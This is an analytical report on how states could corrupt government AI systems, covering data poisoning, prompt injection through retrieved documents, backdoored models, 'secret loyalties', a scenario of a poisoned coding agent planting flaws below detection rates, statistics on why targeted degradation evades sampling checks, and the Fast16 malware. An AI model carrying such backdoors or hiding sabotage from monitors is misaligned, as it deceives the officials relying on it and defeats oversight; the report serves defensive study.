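# State cyber operations against the reliability of government AI systems

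## What it means to attack the reliability of a government's AI

An integrity attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes it give wrong or altered results while it keeps running. The attacker may corrupt a model's training data, the model itself, or the documents and software the model uses to answer questions. Such attacks have become a matter of national security because governments now use AI to sift intelligence, plan military operations and write software. A rival state could do harm by making those systems unreliable, without stealing anything or shutting them down.

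### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security specialists sort attacks by which of three properties they break. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. For AI, the usual example of a breach is theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid to build it. Availability means that a system works when people need it. An attacker can break it by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding. Integrity means that data and systems are still what their owners believe them to be. A model loses its integrity when an outsider plants hidden behaviour in it, even if it still answers promptly and nobody has copied it.

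*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that integrity gets less attention than availability or confidentiality. Companies have a strong reason to prevent outages, which immediately cost them revenue, and the research organisation RAND has published a detailed study of how to protect model weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent guide to preventing tampering.

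The three properties describe an attacker's goals more than the attacker's methods. A spy who has broken into a developer's network to copy a weights file is some of the way to being able to overwrite it, though changing a file requires a different permission from reading it. Language models also make many mistakes without an attacker's involvement, so a wrong answer alone is not a sign of an attack.

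### An intelligence-summary tool, part by part

A defence intelligence agency whose analysts receive several hundred reports a night might buy a tool that condenses them into two pages by morning and answers follow-up questions.

A commercial developer builds the underlying model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer trains it on a smaller, mostly private set of examples of good answers. The agency adds some examples of its own, which are old reports paired with analysts' summaries. The agency then runs the resulting file of weights on its own servers.

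The model's weights contain no information about last night's events, so when an analyst asks a question, the tool searches the agency's archive, and perhaps the web, and gives the model the relevant documents along with the question. This step is called retrieval. The tool also takes input from other programs, such as a translation service or an image-recognition program that counts ships in satellite photographs. An analyst then reads the summary and decides what to pass on. The tool is therefore a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers and analyses information for a person who makes the decision.

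GenAI.mil, the US military's general-purpose AI portal, lets users upload files, retrieves information from documents they supply, and draws on the web for answers, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The web material consists of stored Google search results. Some service members have complained that this default could corrupt their data, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

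| Part of the tool | What an attacker could do | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Publish false or crafted pages where developers collect text | None |
| Private training data | Slip altered examples into the set | Usually an intrusion or an insider |
| Weights | Alter the file or swap it for a poisoned copy | An intrusion or an insider; none to publish a doctored copy of a freely available model |
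| Retrieved documents | Plant false reports or hidden instructions | None for web pages; for a closed archive, some way of getting a document in |
| Connected software | Compromise a supplier, or falsify what one program passes to the next | An intrusion or an insider, at the agency or its supplier |
| The analyst's own checks | Corrupt the public sources that an analyst would consult | None |

Placing false or crafted material in training data is called data poisoning. Strategists are most interested in the poisoning of public data, because the attacker never has to break in. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, contrasts this with two older methods it resembles, hacking, which usually requires entry to a protected system, and propaganda, which requires people to see it. Poisoned text can reach an official who never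 saw the original page, through a model trained on it.

The attacker gives up control, because the material has to get through the developer's filters, be selected for a training run, and then shift the model's behaviour in the intended direction. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation.

An attacker inside the developer's network is much more likely to succeed, because they can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet private post-training data less strictly than web text, because they expect problems in web text. Outsiders can sometimes influence training too, since some developers use ratings from ordinary users to improve their models. An outsider could coax a model into bad answers and then give each one a thumbs-up.

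Weights are harder to reach. Banerjee and Aarne rate crude changes to them as a lesser threat because developers save snapshots during training and would see a sudden drop in quality. They worry more about an attacker training a poisoned model elsewhere and substituting it for the real one. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, an attacker could do this without breaking in, by publishing a doctored copy and hoping that the agency or one of its contractors downloads it. Provenance, a record of where a model or dataset came from and who has changed it, is meant to catch such tampering.

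When an AI system retrieves documents from an archive, a false document there can affect the next morning's summary without any retraining, and its direct effect ends when somebody removes it. The document may contain lies or a prompt injection, which is hidden text that the system follows as an instruction when it reads the document. Even classified intelligence archives are exposed, because they are full of text that adversaries wrote, such as intercepted messages and captured papers. A rival who knows that a model will process those papers can use them to attack the system without hacking into it.

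The translation service and the ship-counting program are part of the tool's supply chain, meaning the outside data, models, software and services from which an AI system is built. One program's output becomes another's input, so if the ship-counting program miscounts, the language model will write a fluent paragraph about the wrong number.

A good human analyst will still check an AI tool's surprising claim against another source, but Hershkovitz points out a weakness in that safeguard. Analysts and models both rely on Wikipedia, scientific literature and other public references, so a corrupted entry may cause the tool to make a mistake and then appear to confirm it when the analyst checks.

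### Kinds of integrity attack

However an attacker gets in, the attack can degrade the system in general or in targeted ways. General degradation lowers accuracy across all the system's work. A tool that summarises reports, for example, would drop figures, confuse names and miss the main point on every subject. Targeted degradation causes errors only on chosen subjects, places or kinds of input. The same tool might summarise everything well except reports about one country's submarines, whose numbers it would understate. If those reports made up 2% of the total and the tool got half of them wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point, but it would no longer be reliable on those submarines.

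Slanted output misleads more through emphasis than through error. Each sentence in a summary could be defensible while the summary as a whole favours the attacker's side of a dispute. Banerjee and Aarne consider a broad political slant the least worrying form of planted behaviour, since evaluators can expose it by asking a model many politically sensitive questions. They add that because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, any official test of bias could itself become a political dispute.

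A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Without the trigger, the model performs normally, including in tests. Banerjee and Aarne describe a drone that works properly until it detects a certain visual marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage the target. Hershkovitz sees backdoors as attractive because an attacker could install one years before a crisis and leave it dormant.

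These kinds overlap. A backdoor can produce targeted degradation, with the name of a submarine class as the trigger. The two then differ only in how narrow the trigger is and whether the designer meant to hide the behaviour from testers. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for IAPS, use different categories. They call the loss of capability "sabotage" and planted behaviour that serves the attacker "subversion". Subversion includes slant, backdoors and "secret loyalties", in which a model would secretly scheme on someone's behalf without needing a trigger. They regard secret loyalties as the gravest long-term danger, but judged that the models of the time could not yet behave that way. Targeted degradation fits both categories, since a tool that understates submarine numbers has lost a capability and also serves someone's interests. "Degradation" and "backdoor" are therefore more useful terms, because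 they describe what the system does without specifying whose interests it serves.

### How far governments depend on AI

The effect of an attack on a government's AI depends partly on how widely the government uses it. The best figures are for the United States. Banerjee and Aarne write in their summary that over 60% of federal employees use AI daily. In the body of the report, they make the weaker claim that 64% use it daily or several times a week, citing a survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young.

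Other survey evidence suggests much lower use. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* reports that 21% of public-sector employees surveyed by the polling company Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 used AI daily or several times a week, and 43% used it at least a few times a year. Gallup's figures cover more than the federal workforce, which explains some of the gap but probably not a threefold difference. The lower figure is the safer estimate for government as a whole, though it has likely risen. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 32% of all US employees, public and private, used AI at least a few times a week in August.

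The number of AI projects has also grown quickly from a modest base. The White House budget office's 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI at 56 federal agencies, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Summarisation was among the common uses, and only about half of the entries (1,818) had reached a pilot or full deployment. NASA alone reported 425 uses, a rise of roughly 2,260%. A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop, a trade news site, that the overall growth probably reflected better reporting and new uses, as well as NASA's increase.

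The armed forces have moved faster. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said it had 80,000 AI users when it launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, and that 1.5 million people were using the platform by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September, Graham (2026) reported a senior official's figure of more than 2 million users in one week. The whole workforce, military and civilian, is about three million (Fortune, 2026). The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, says staff deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, in the platform's first six months. All these numbers come from the department, which has an interest in showing success, and they measure how widely staff use the tools more than how much they rely on them. Much of the praise that BGR found was about memos, slide decks and paperwork for awards.

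Maven Smart System is a different case, because commanders use it to choose targets. The company Palantir develops the platform, which gathers drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps into one display. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how image-recognition models mark possible targets, people confirm the labels, and language models answer questions about the results and user-uploaded documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates about 80,000 a year or so later, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

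All US combatant commands now use Maven, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a licence of 1 October opened the system to every Marine command. According to the same article, officials say it processes about six million pages of text a day and credit it with helping US forces identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran.

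The Pentagon's AI chief told the conference that Defense One covered that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. That saves labour, but it also leaves fewer independent systems whose disagreements could reveal an error. Up to the time CSIS wrote, Maven's language-model functions ran only on Anthropic's Claude models. A Pentagon official quoted there said the department would never again depend on one vendor in that way. He was concerned about a contract dispute, but relying on one company's model also gives attackers a single target.

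Public figures on AI use are much harder to find for the operators of power grids, water systems and hospitals. Hershkovitz names critical infrastructure among the fields that AI now informs, but this is a judgement about direction, not a measurement. The nearest proxy is Gallup's breakdown by industry for August 2026, in which 29% of employees in finance used AI daily, against 8% to 17% in most other industries. These figures tell us something about office work at a bank, but they don't show whether an AI system balances the load on a grid. A claim that infrastructure already depends on AI needs better support.

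### Possible, wanted, or done

Writers on the subject often conflate three claims: that a state could corrupt a rival's AI, that a state would want to, and that a state has done so. Banerjee and Aarne, for example, write that integrity attacks are already occurring, but the case they cite is a lone security researcher who planted text in public code repositories. If their account is right, it is evidence that the method works outside a laboratory, but not that any government wants to use it or has done so.

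Experiments on models and measurements of chatbots and other systems in public use each help determine whether an attack is technically possible. Tests of defences indicate how much of the danger would remain once a careful agency had protected itself. An experiment showing that a method works on a given model under given conditions does not establish that an intelligence service has tried it.

Assessing motive requires other evidence. Strategic arguments can help identify what a state would gain and risk. Past state malware that falsified industrial or scientific results shows what governments have been willing to do to other kinds of machines. Military planning documents show what officials fear or are preparing for, which may differ from what their rivals intend.

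Only incident reports, official accusations and forensic work can establish whether an attack has happened and who carried it out, and there is little public evidence of actual state campaigns. Attribution can be especially hard for poisoned data, because anyone can publish a web page, and the page may not have been aimed at the model that was eventually trained on it.

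## Why a state would degrade a rival's AI, and why it might not

A spy service that gets inside a rival's AI developer will usually want to copy its work. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece on Chinese espionage, is mostly about the theft of unreleased American models, which could strengthen China's armed forces and help its companies catch up. It gives one paragraph to the possibility that China could sabotage AI meant for American defence or critical infrastructure. That balance seems about right, because a stolen model is useful to the thief immediately, whereas a sabotaged one helps only if the rival relies on it and it fails in a way that suits the saboteur. A state therefore needs a particular reason to prefer sabotage.

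### What an attacker gains

One reason is deniability. If a missile hits a data centre, the owner knows within minutes that somebody attacked it. If a new model comes out slightly worse than its developers hoped, they will look for a bug in their own code first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, note that training runs are unpredictable anyway, which gives a saboteur cover. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.)

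A state can also prepare an attack in advance and use it later. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives in 2028 poisoning the training data of an AI coding agent that writes much of America's software. The agent plants exploitable flaws in code for American customers, at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary AI mistakes. Chinese intelligence later uses the flaws to get into banks, military systems and infrastructure in one coordinated attack. The scenario is fictional and needs a lot to go right, but it shows why a state might prepare early. The damage would come in a crisis, when the victim has no time to retrain or replace anything.

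Waiting a long time to use a backdoor is risky because developers often replace their models. A backdoor in today's model helps in a war three years from now only if the agency still runs that model or its successors have inherited the flaw. The coding scenario avoids this problem because flawed software stays in use after the model that wrote it is replaced.

Degradation can waste more of a rival's money than an outage would, because the rival keeps paying for the system and building on its output until somebody notices. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, the developer finds the tampering after nine months. By then nobody can tell good code from bad, so companies and agencies have to rewrite years of work, and Chinese software firms gain market share.

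A state might be able to undermine a rival's trust in its AI without carrying out an attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate about deterrence and artificial superintelligence (ASI) by IAPS researcher Delaney, suggests that China could falsely claim to have backdoored American training runs. US officials might then stop trusting their own models for sensitive military work, where the models would do most to shift the balance of power. A bluff gives up deniability, and officials might not believe it. But it takes little effort, and the developer would struggle to prove that its model had no backdoor.

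### What an attacker risks

The attacker often can't tell whether an operation worked. To learn that a doctored summary misled an admiral, a spy service needs a source close to the admiral, and a service with such a source may prefer to leave the summaries intact and read them. The errors may also harm the attacker. A tool that undercounts the attacker's submarines might make a rival usefully complacent, but one that misreports an exercise as an invasion could start a war that neither government wanted. This risk is greater for more important systems, which are also the most tempting targets.

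An attacker that sabotages a model can also lose its access for spying. An intruder in a developer's network can steal secrets until someone notices. Changing files leaves evidence, and engineers who investigate a model's odd behaviour may find the intruder. Banerjee and Aarne add that even rich states have a limited stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker, and may not want to waste them on lesser targets.

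China has another reason to hold back, because it uses American models and so has an interest in their quality. The Cipher Brief reports that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models, and that some people believe the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on ChatGPT's outputs. Poisoning public text could also harm the attacker's own models, since Chinese and American developers collect much of the same web text. An attacker can tell its own developers what to filter out, but filtering gets harder once other sites have copied or paraphrased the material, and anyone who receives the warning might reveal the operation.

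A state whose operation is discovered also risks retaliation. Banerjee and Aarne count diplomatic consequences and reprisals among the main constraints on states. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the US declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Quietly reducing the accuracy of a summarising tool would fall far short of that threshold, but corrupting a missile-warning system might meet it.

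These drawbacks matter more to some states than to others. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. Russia probably also has less to lose from polluted training data or a reprisal in kind. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of North Korea, which would have a strong incentive to backdoor American AI agents if it learned that the US government was using them to speed up its paperwork. The most likely saboteur may be a state that is no longer in the AI race, which an analysis limited to China and the United States would leave out.

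### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known strategic argument about AI sabotage concerns superintelligence, a much bigger target than a government's summarising tool. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state that had it alone might develop new weapons fast enough to overpower even a nuclear-armed rival. It might also lose control of the system, which would threaten everybody. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it finished, and because every government could foresee this, none would dare to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD).

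They expect the sabotage to escalate in steps. A state begins with espionage to find out what its rival is building, then covertly degrades the project, for instance by spoiling training runs. If that isn't enough, it turns to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Delaney's version of this escalation includes hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating leading researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear detonations high above the United States to destroy electronics. He thinks China is much less likely to use the more extreme measures.

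Only the covert degradation of a project is an integrity attack as this report uses the term. Most steps on the ladder are open attacks that stop things from working, and the debate about MAIM is largely about those.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a rough probability. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence alone. If China expects this, he puts a 60% chance on it attacking hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it attacks, he puts a 60% chance on the United States backing down. The combined probability is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgements, and the second covers attacks ranging from malware to nuclear weapons, so the combined figure does not estimate the chance of covert degradation.

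### Would the threat work?

Much of the criticism starts from the comparison with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is unmistakable, and a government knows at once that it must respond. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has no such moment, because a leading state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that MAIM in its present form doesn't meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it.

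Even a clear red line would be of little use to a state that couldn't see whether its rival had crossed it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) examines this difficulty in detail. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to see. Senior American policymakers said they were surprised when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Development is also spread over many laboratories and sites, and a breakthrough might come faster than an intelligence service could confirm it. Each side also has a motive to publish false information that makes its programme look less advanced than it is.

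A government working from such evidence might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, conclude that the rival was pursuing superintelligence, and attack needlessly. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and act too late. Fear of missing a breakthrough makes a mistaken attack more likely, because a state that believes its survival is at stake won't want to wait for better information. The espionage also creates tension, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the research as well.

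Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised another set of objections in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, published by the research organisation RAND, and Mazarr restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The three argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so isn't credible. A state that won the race before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack, which gives it a reason to go faster. They also warned that if each government watched the other for a danger that neither could define, the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

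A strong objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it may give states too little reason to comply. Deterrence works when defying a threat would leave a state worse off than complying. Under MAIM, a state loses its AI programme either way, by giving it up or by having it wrecked. If the two outcomes are nearly the same, a determined government has little to lose by defying the threat.

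Sabotage may also have limited effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as a promising alternative to an AI race, but finds it implausible that deterrence would permanently halt progress rather than slow it. It also warns that if developers became very hard to hack or otherwise sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that security would have to be strong enough to keep powerful models from terrorists yet weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere, which leaves a narrow workable range. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high.

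Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that some critics judge mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) by the standards of mutual assured destruction (MAD). MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, so the victim must know who attacked and still be able to strike back. MAIM is pre-emptive, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Developers who expect sabotage have a reason to slow down even if they could not identify the saboteur.

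They propose one red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and build their own successors. They say that in most projections this process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact thresholds. For example, no state has taken down the US power grid by cyberattack, although nobody has published the precise point at which the United States would respond with force.

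They partly answer the RAND team's point about incentives by arguing that a state set on racing at all costs would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and might switch to less alarming methods. They accept the danger of misread intelligence and escalation but blame it on the race for superintelligence itself. In their view, governments will spy on each other's projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever strategists recommend, so agreed steps and inspections can only help.

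That last argument is the strongest part of the reply, but it leaves the observability problem mostly unsolved. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the inspection methods a state would use to decide when to act are at an early stage. Much also depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge unevenly and in many small steps, in which case no single moment would justify an attack. He proposes that the two governments promise not to pre-empt each other, and that AI infrastructure be dispersed and hardened so that a first strike couldn't succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also centres on resilience. Under MAIM, states would do nearly the opposite and avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

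The claim that deterrence can work without attribution is plausible for a wrecked data centre but weaker for covert degradation. A developer who thinks a training run failed by accident hasn't received a threat and has no reason to slow down. For the failure to serve as a warning, somebody has to reveal that it was sabotage, which removes much of the deniability. A state can delay a rival with hidden degradation or frighten it with known sabotage, but it is hard to see how one operation could do both well.

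### Sabotaging development and corrupting a system in use

MAIM is a theory about stopping a rival from finishing a new and dangerous AI system. It has little bearing on whether a state would corrupt the tools a rival's officials already use, and the two operations differ in most practical respects.

| | Sabotage of AI development | Corruption of government AI in use |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Delay or weaken the next generation of AI | Mislead officials, or make a tool fail when they need it |
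| Target | A small number of developers and their data centres | Models, archives and suppliers at many agencies |
| Best time to act | Before training finishes | Often years before a crisis, or during one |
| Likely sign of trouble | Training costs more, or the model scores below expectations | Particular answers turn out to be wrong |
| Use as a threat | Can deter if the rival knows about it | Works best if the rival never knows, apart from a bluff meant to spread distrust |

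The motive for corrupting a system in use doesn't depend on superintelligence. A navy that wants an enemy to miscount its submarines has the same reason to deceive a mediocre AI tool as a brilliant one, if the enemy's analysts rely on it. The attacker doesn't need to judge how close a rival is to a technical threshold. The objections about red lines and observability therefore matter much less here, but an attacker still has to worry that the operation might not work, that it could lose its access, and that the rival could retaliate.

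The categories overlap. If an attacker poisons a model during training and an agency later buys it, the attack on development also becomes an attack on government. Planting bugs in the software that runs the training is clearly an attack on development. Banerjee and Aarne leave this method out of their analysis but consider it quite plausible, especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China.

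### Is today's AI worth sabotaging?

Banerjee and Aarne concede that states are unlikely to put substantial resources into sabotaging AI at its current level, because the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI and AI is not yet instrumental in developing weapons. Past state sabotage targeted military technology or critical infrastructure, as when the Stuxnet malware struck Iran's nuclear programme. They expect AI to become as important as those targets in the near future, and to attract sabotage when it does.

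The paper's concession is limited to sabotage, by which it means making a model less capable. It doesn't express the same doubt about backdoors, and it still names states as the most likely perpetrators of integrity attacks in general.

US forces' use of Maven, the targeting platform, in the 2026 war with Iran challenges Banerjee and Aarne's point about weapons. Maven doesn't design weapons, so their premise as written may still hold. But they expected sabotage once AI became central to weapons systems and their development, and a platform that helps commanders choose what to bomb comes close to that. An adversary facing an American air campaign would have an obvious reason to want Maven's labels to be wrong.

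The premise about a race has more support, at least on Mazarr's reading. He describes the pace of AI investment in the United States and China as breakneck, but finds that neither government seems to expect a sudden and decisive defeat. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. China has little reason to sabotage an American training run if it does not fear imminent defeat.

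So the concession still looks reasonable for AI development but out of date for military systems in use. This conclusion is only about motive. Maven's importance gives Iran or anyone else a reason to corrupt it, but it isn't evidence that anyone has tried.

### How hard degradation is to notice

A state's willingness to degrade a rival's AI also depends on the chance of getting caught. Banerjee and Aarne describe attacks that lower a model's capabilities as "relatively straightforward to detect" through performance monitoring and standard tests. Simple statistics show when this is true.

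Suppose that an agency's tool normally gets 5% of its cases wrong, and that staff check a random sample of its work against independent evidence. They want a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and that catches a real deterioration 80% of the time. If p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ the new one, the number of cases they must check is approximately:

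n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The gap between the two error rates matters most, because the formula divides by it and then squares the result. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

Banerjee and Aarne are right about general degradation. If it raises the tool's error rate from 5% to 7% across all its work, the agency needs to check about 820 cases to detect it. At 15 minutes per case, one person could finish in about five weeks. For tasks with known answers, a computer could run the same number of test questions in minutes.

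Now suppose the attacker raises errors to 50%, but only on a subject that makes up 1% of inputs. The overall error rate becomes 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50%, or 5.45%. To notice that change in a random sample, the agency has to check about 15,000 cases, which would take the same person nearly two years. Around 150 of those cases would concern the affected subject, and the tool would have got about 75 of them wrong.

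If the agency knows which subject to examine, it needs to check only five cases and can raise the alarm when two or more are wrong. A healthy tool would trigger the alarm about 2% of the time, and the corrupted one about 81% of the time.

| What the attacker did | What the agency checks | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raised errors from 5% to 7% on everything | A random sample | About 820 |
| Raised errors from 5% to 50% on 1% of inputs | A random sample | About 15,000 |
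| The same | Twelve cases from each of 100 equal-sized subjects | 1,200 |
| The same | Only the affected subject | 5 |

An agency that doesn't know which subject the attacker chose can still do much better than random sampling. It can divide the work into 100 subjects of equal size, check twelve cases from each, and investigate any subject with five or more errors. This takes 1,200 checks, catches the corrupted subject about 80% of the time, and raises a false alarm less than 2% of the time. But the agency's categories have to match the attacker's choice. If the tool fails only on one class of submarine and the agency files all naval reports together, the average will again hide the errors.

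The numbers also understate the defender's difficulty. They hold only if staff can find out the right answer, which for a secret foreign weapons programme may take years, and if the agency knows the old error rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample too, it needs roughly twice as many cases in each of the two periods. A rise of less than half a percentage point could also easily come from a software update or a change in the mix of reports.

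Banerjee and Aarne's claim therefore holds for general degradation but not for targeted degradation, unless the defender has a good idea of where to look. They partly anticipate this by treating backdoors as harder to find and by having the saboteurs in their 2028 scenario keep the number of flaws within the normal range. Backdoors are the extreme case of targeted degradation. If none of the sampled cases contains the trigger, the backdoor doesn't change the measured error rate, whether the defender checks five cases or 15,000.

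The same arithmetic makes Delaney's bluff more troublesome. A government that claims to have corrupted a rival's system on one unnamed subject can leave that rival with thousands of cases to check, even if the claim is false. A spy who learns which subject the attackers chose could shorten the checking to an afternoon.

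## Fast16 and Stuxnet, state malware that falsified results

Fast16 is malware from 2005 that changed the results of engineering simulations rather than stealing files or crashing computers. It got into machines that ran a few specialised programs and altered some of the numbers those programs produced. Only a small circle knew what it did until April 2026, when SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne, published the first public analysis.

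Fast16 and the better-known Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, are the closest precedents for an attack that leaves a rival's system running but makes its results wrong, though neither attacked AI. They are also good evidence that at least one government has thought this kind of attack worth years of work.

### How Fast16 picked its targets

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes the malware's two main parts. A carrier program installed the malware and copied it from one Windows computer to the next. A driver, a low-level program that runs inside the operating system, did the sabotage. It sat between the disk and the rest of the machine, so it could rewrite a program's instructions as the computer loaded them. The user would see the simulation software start and run as usual.

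The driver left almost all software unchanged. It checked only program files that bore the mark of Intel's compiler, a tool that turns source code into a program a computer can run. It compared each of those files with 101 rules. Each rule paired a short pattern of machine instructions with an action for the driver to take when it found that pattern. Some patterns had blanks that could match anything, so one rule could cover slightly different versions of the same code. Some rules took effect only after others had matched. Most of the changes redirected the program from one instruction to another, but one was much larger, a block of arithmetic that rescaled the numbers in three of the program's internal lists.

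SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period for the patterns. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and all were tools for precise calculation in fields such as civil engineering and physics. The best candidates for the target were LS-DYNA, an American program used to simulate crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a platform for modelling water. SentinelLABS couldn't tell which of them the attackers targeted, or what the altered numbers represented.

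Reversemode, an independent specialist, ran into the same difficulty that month in *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026). With the complete code, Reversemode reconstructed the inserted arithmetic in detail but did not know what the altered values measured. The code left values unchanged up to a certain point, reduced them linearly beyond it, and finally held them at a fixed level. Reversemode guessed that the attackers wanted engineers to think a material was stronger than it was, but admitted it had no solid evidence.

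### Symantec's findings

In May 2026, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and also identified AUTODYN, a similar program. The company's researchers, some of whom had helped to decipher Stuxnet, found three sabotage routines. Two of them, one for LS-DYNA and one for AUTODYN, checked that the user was simulating high explosives and altered the results only once the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec concludes from that threshold that the attackers wanted to spoil simulations of nuclear weapons.

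These two routines changed the results gradually. The LS-DYNA routine scaled values down linearly, from 100% of the true value at the starting density to 1% at twice that density. A simulation that got a tenth of the way between those densities would show values about 10% too low, and the user would see no sudden jump. The AUTODYN routine reduced values at different rates for different versions of the program, ending at between 8% and 42% of the true value. The remaining routine cut its outputs to 10% of the true value at once.

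Because of these conditions, an infected copy of LS-DYNA would still simulate car crashes correctly. An engineer who suspected the software and ran a standard test problem would probably have found nothing wrong. This is a very pure case of targeted degradation. It also resembles a backdoor triggered by the work the attacker wants to ruin, so nobody had to send a signal or be watching at the time.

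Symantec also found that the 101 rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different version of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN. It takes this as a sign that the attackers kept up with their targets' software updates for years. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that worked with Symantec, agrees, and describes an operation lasting several years in its analysis, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*.

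The groups don't seem to follow the order in which the versions came out. In Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Symantec's researchers told the journalist Kim Zetter that the developers probably added rules for each version when the targeted engineers started using it. If so, somebody may have been keeping the developers informed about which version was in use. This reading is plausible, but it rests on the layout of the rules in the only public copy of Fast16 and assumes that the developers added new groups at the end of the list.

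### The same wrong answer on a second computer

An engineer who gets a strange result will often rerun the calculation on another machine. Fast16 could defeat that check because its carrier kept searching the network for other Windows computers and copying itself to them. Two infected machines would produce the same false result.

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who led SentinelOne's research, says this was deliberate. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the second computer would give "the right wrong answer" (Fountain, 2026, *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*). The code can't prove that intention, because malware also has to spread to find the machine that runs the simulations, and its designers may have had only that in mind. Either way, a suspicious engineer who repeated the calculation on a second infected computer would have got the same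 wrong answer.

The attackers seem to have limited Fast16's spread to keep it secret. Symantec found that before copying itself to a new computer, Fast16 checked that the computer was on the local network. It also did not spread from a machine that had any of 18 security products installed. Repeating the simulation on a computer in another building with its own network would therefore have given the correct answer, as would using a different simulation program or a version of LS-DYNA that the rules didn't yet cover.

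The targeted engineers may have stumbled on that last possibility. One group of rules covers an older version of the software but appears to have been added after the group for a newer version. Symantec suggests that the users went back to the old version when their results looked wrong, and that the attackers then added rules for it. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal. If the suggestion is right, going back was a sensible response and probably gave the users correct results for a while.

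### What is still unknown about its effects

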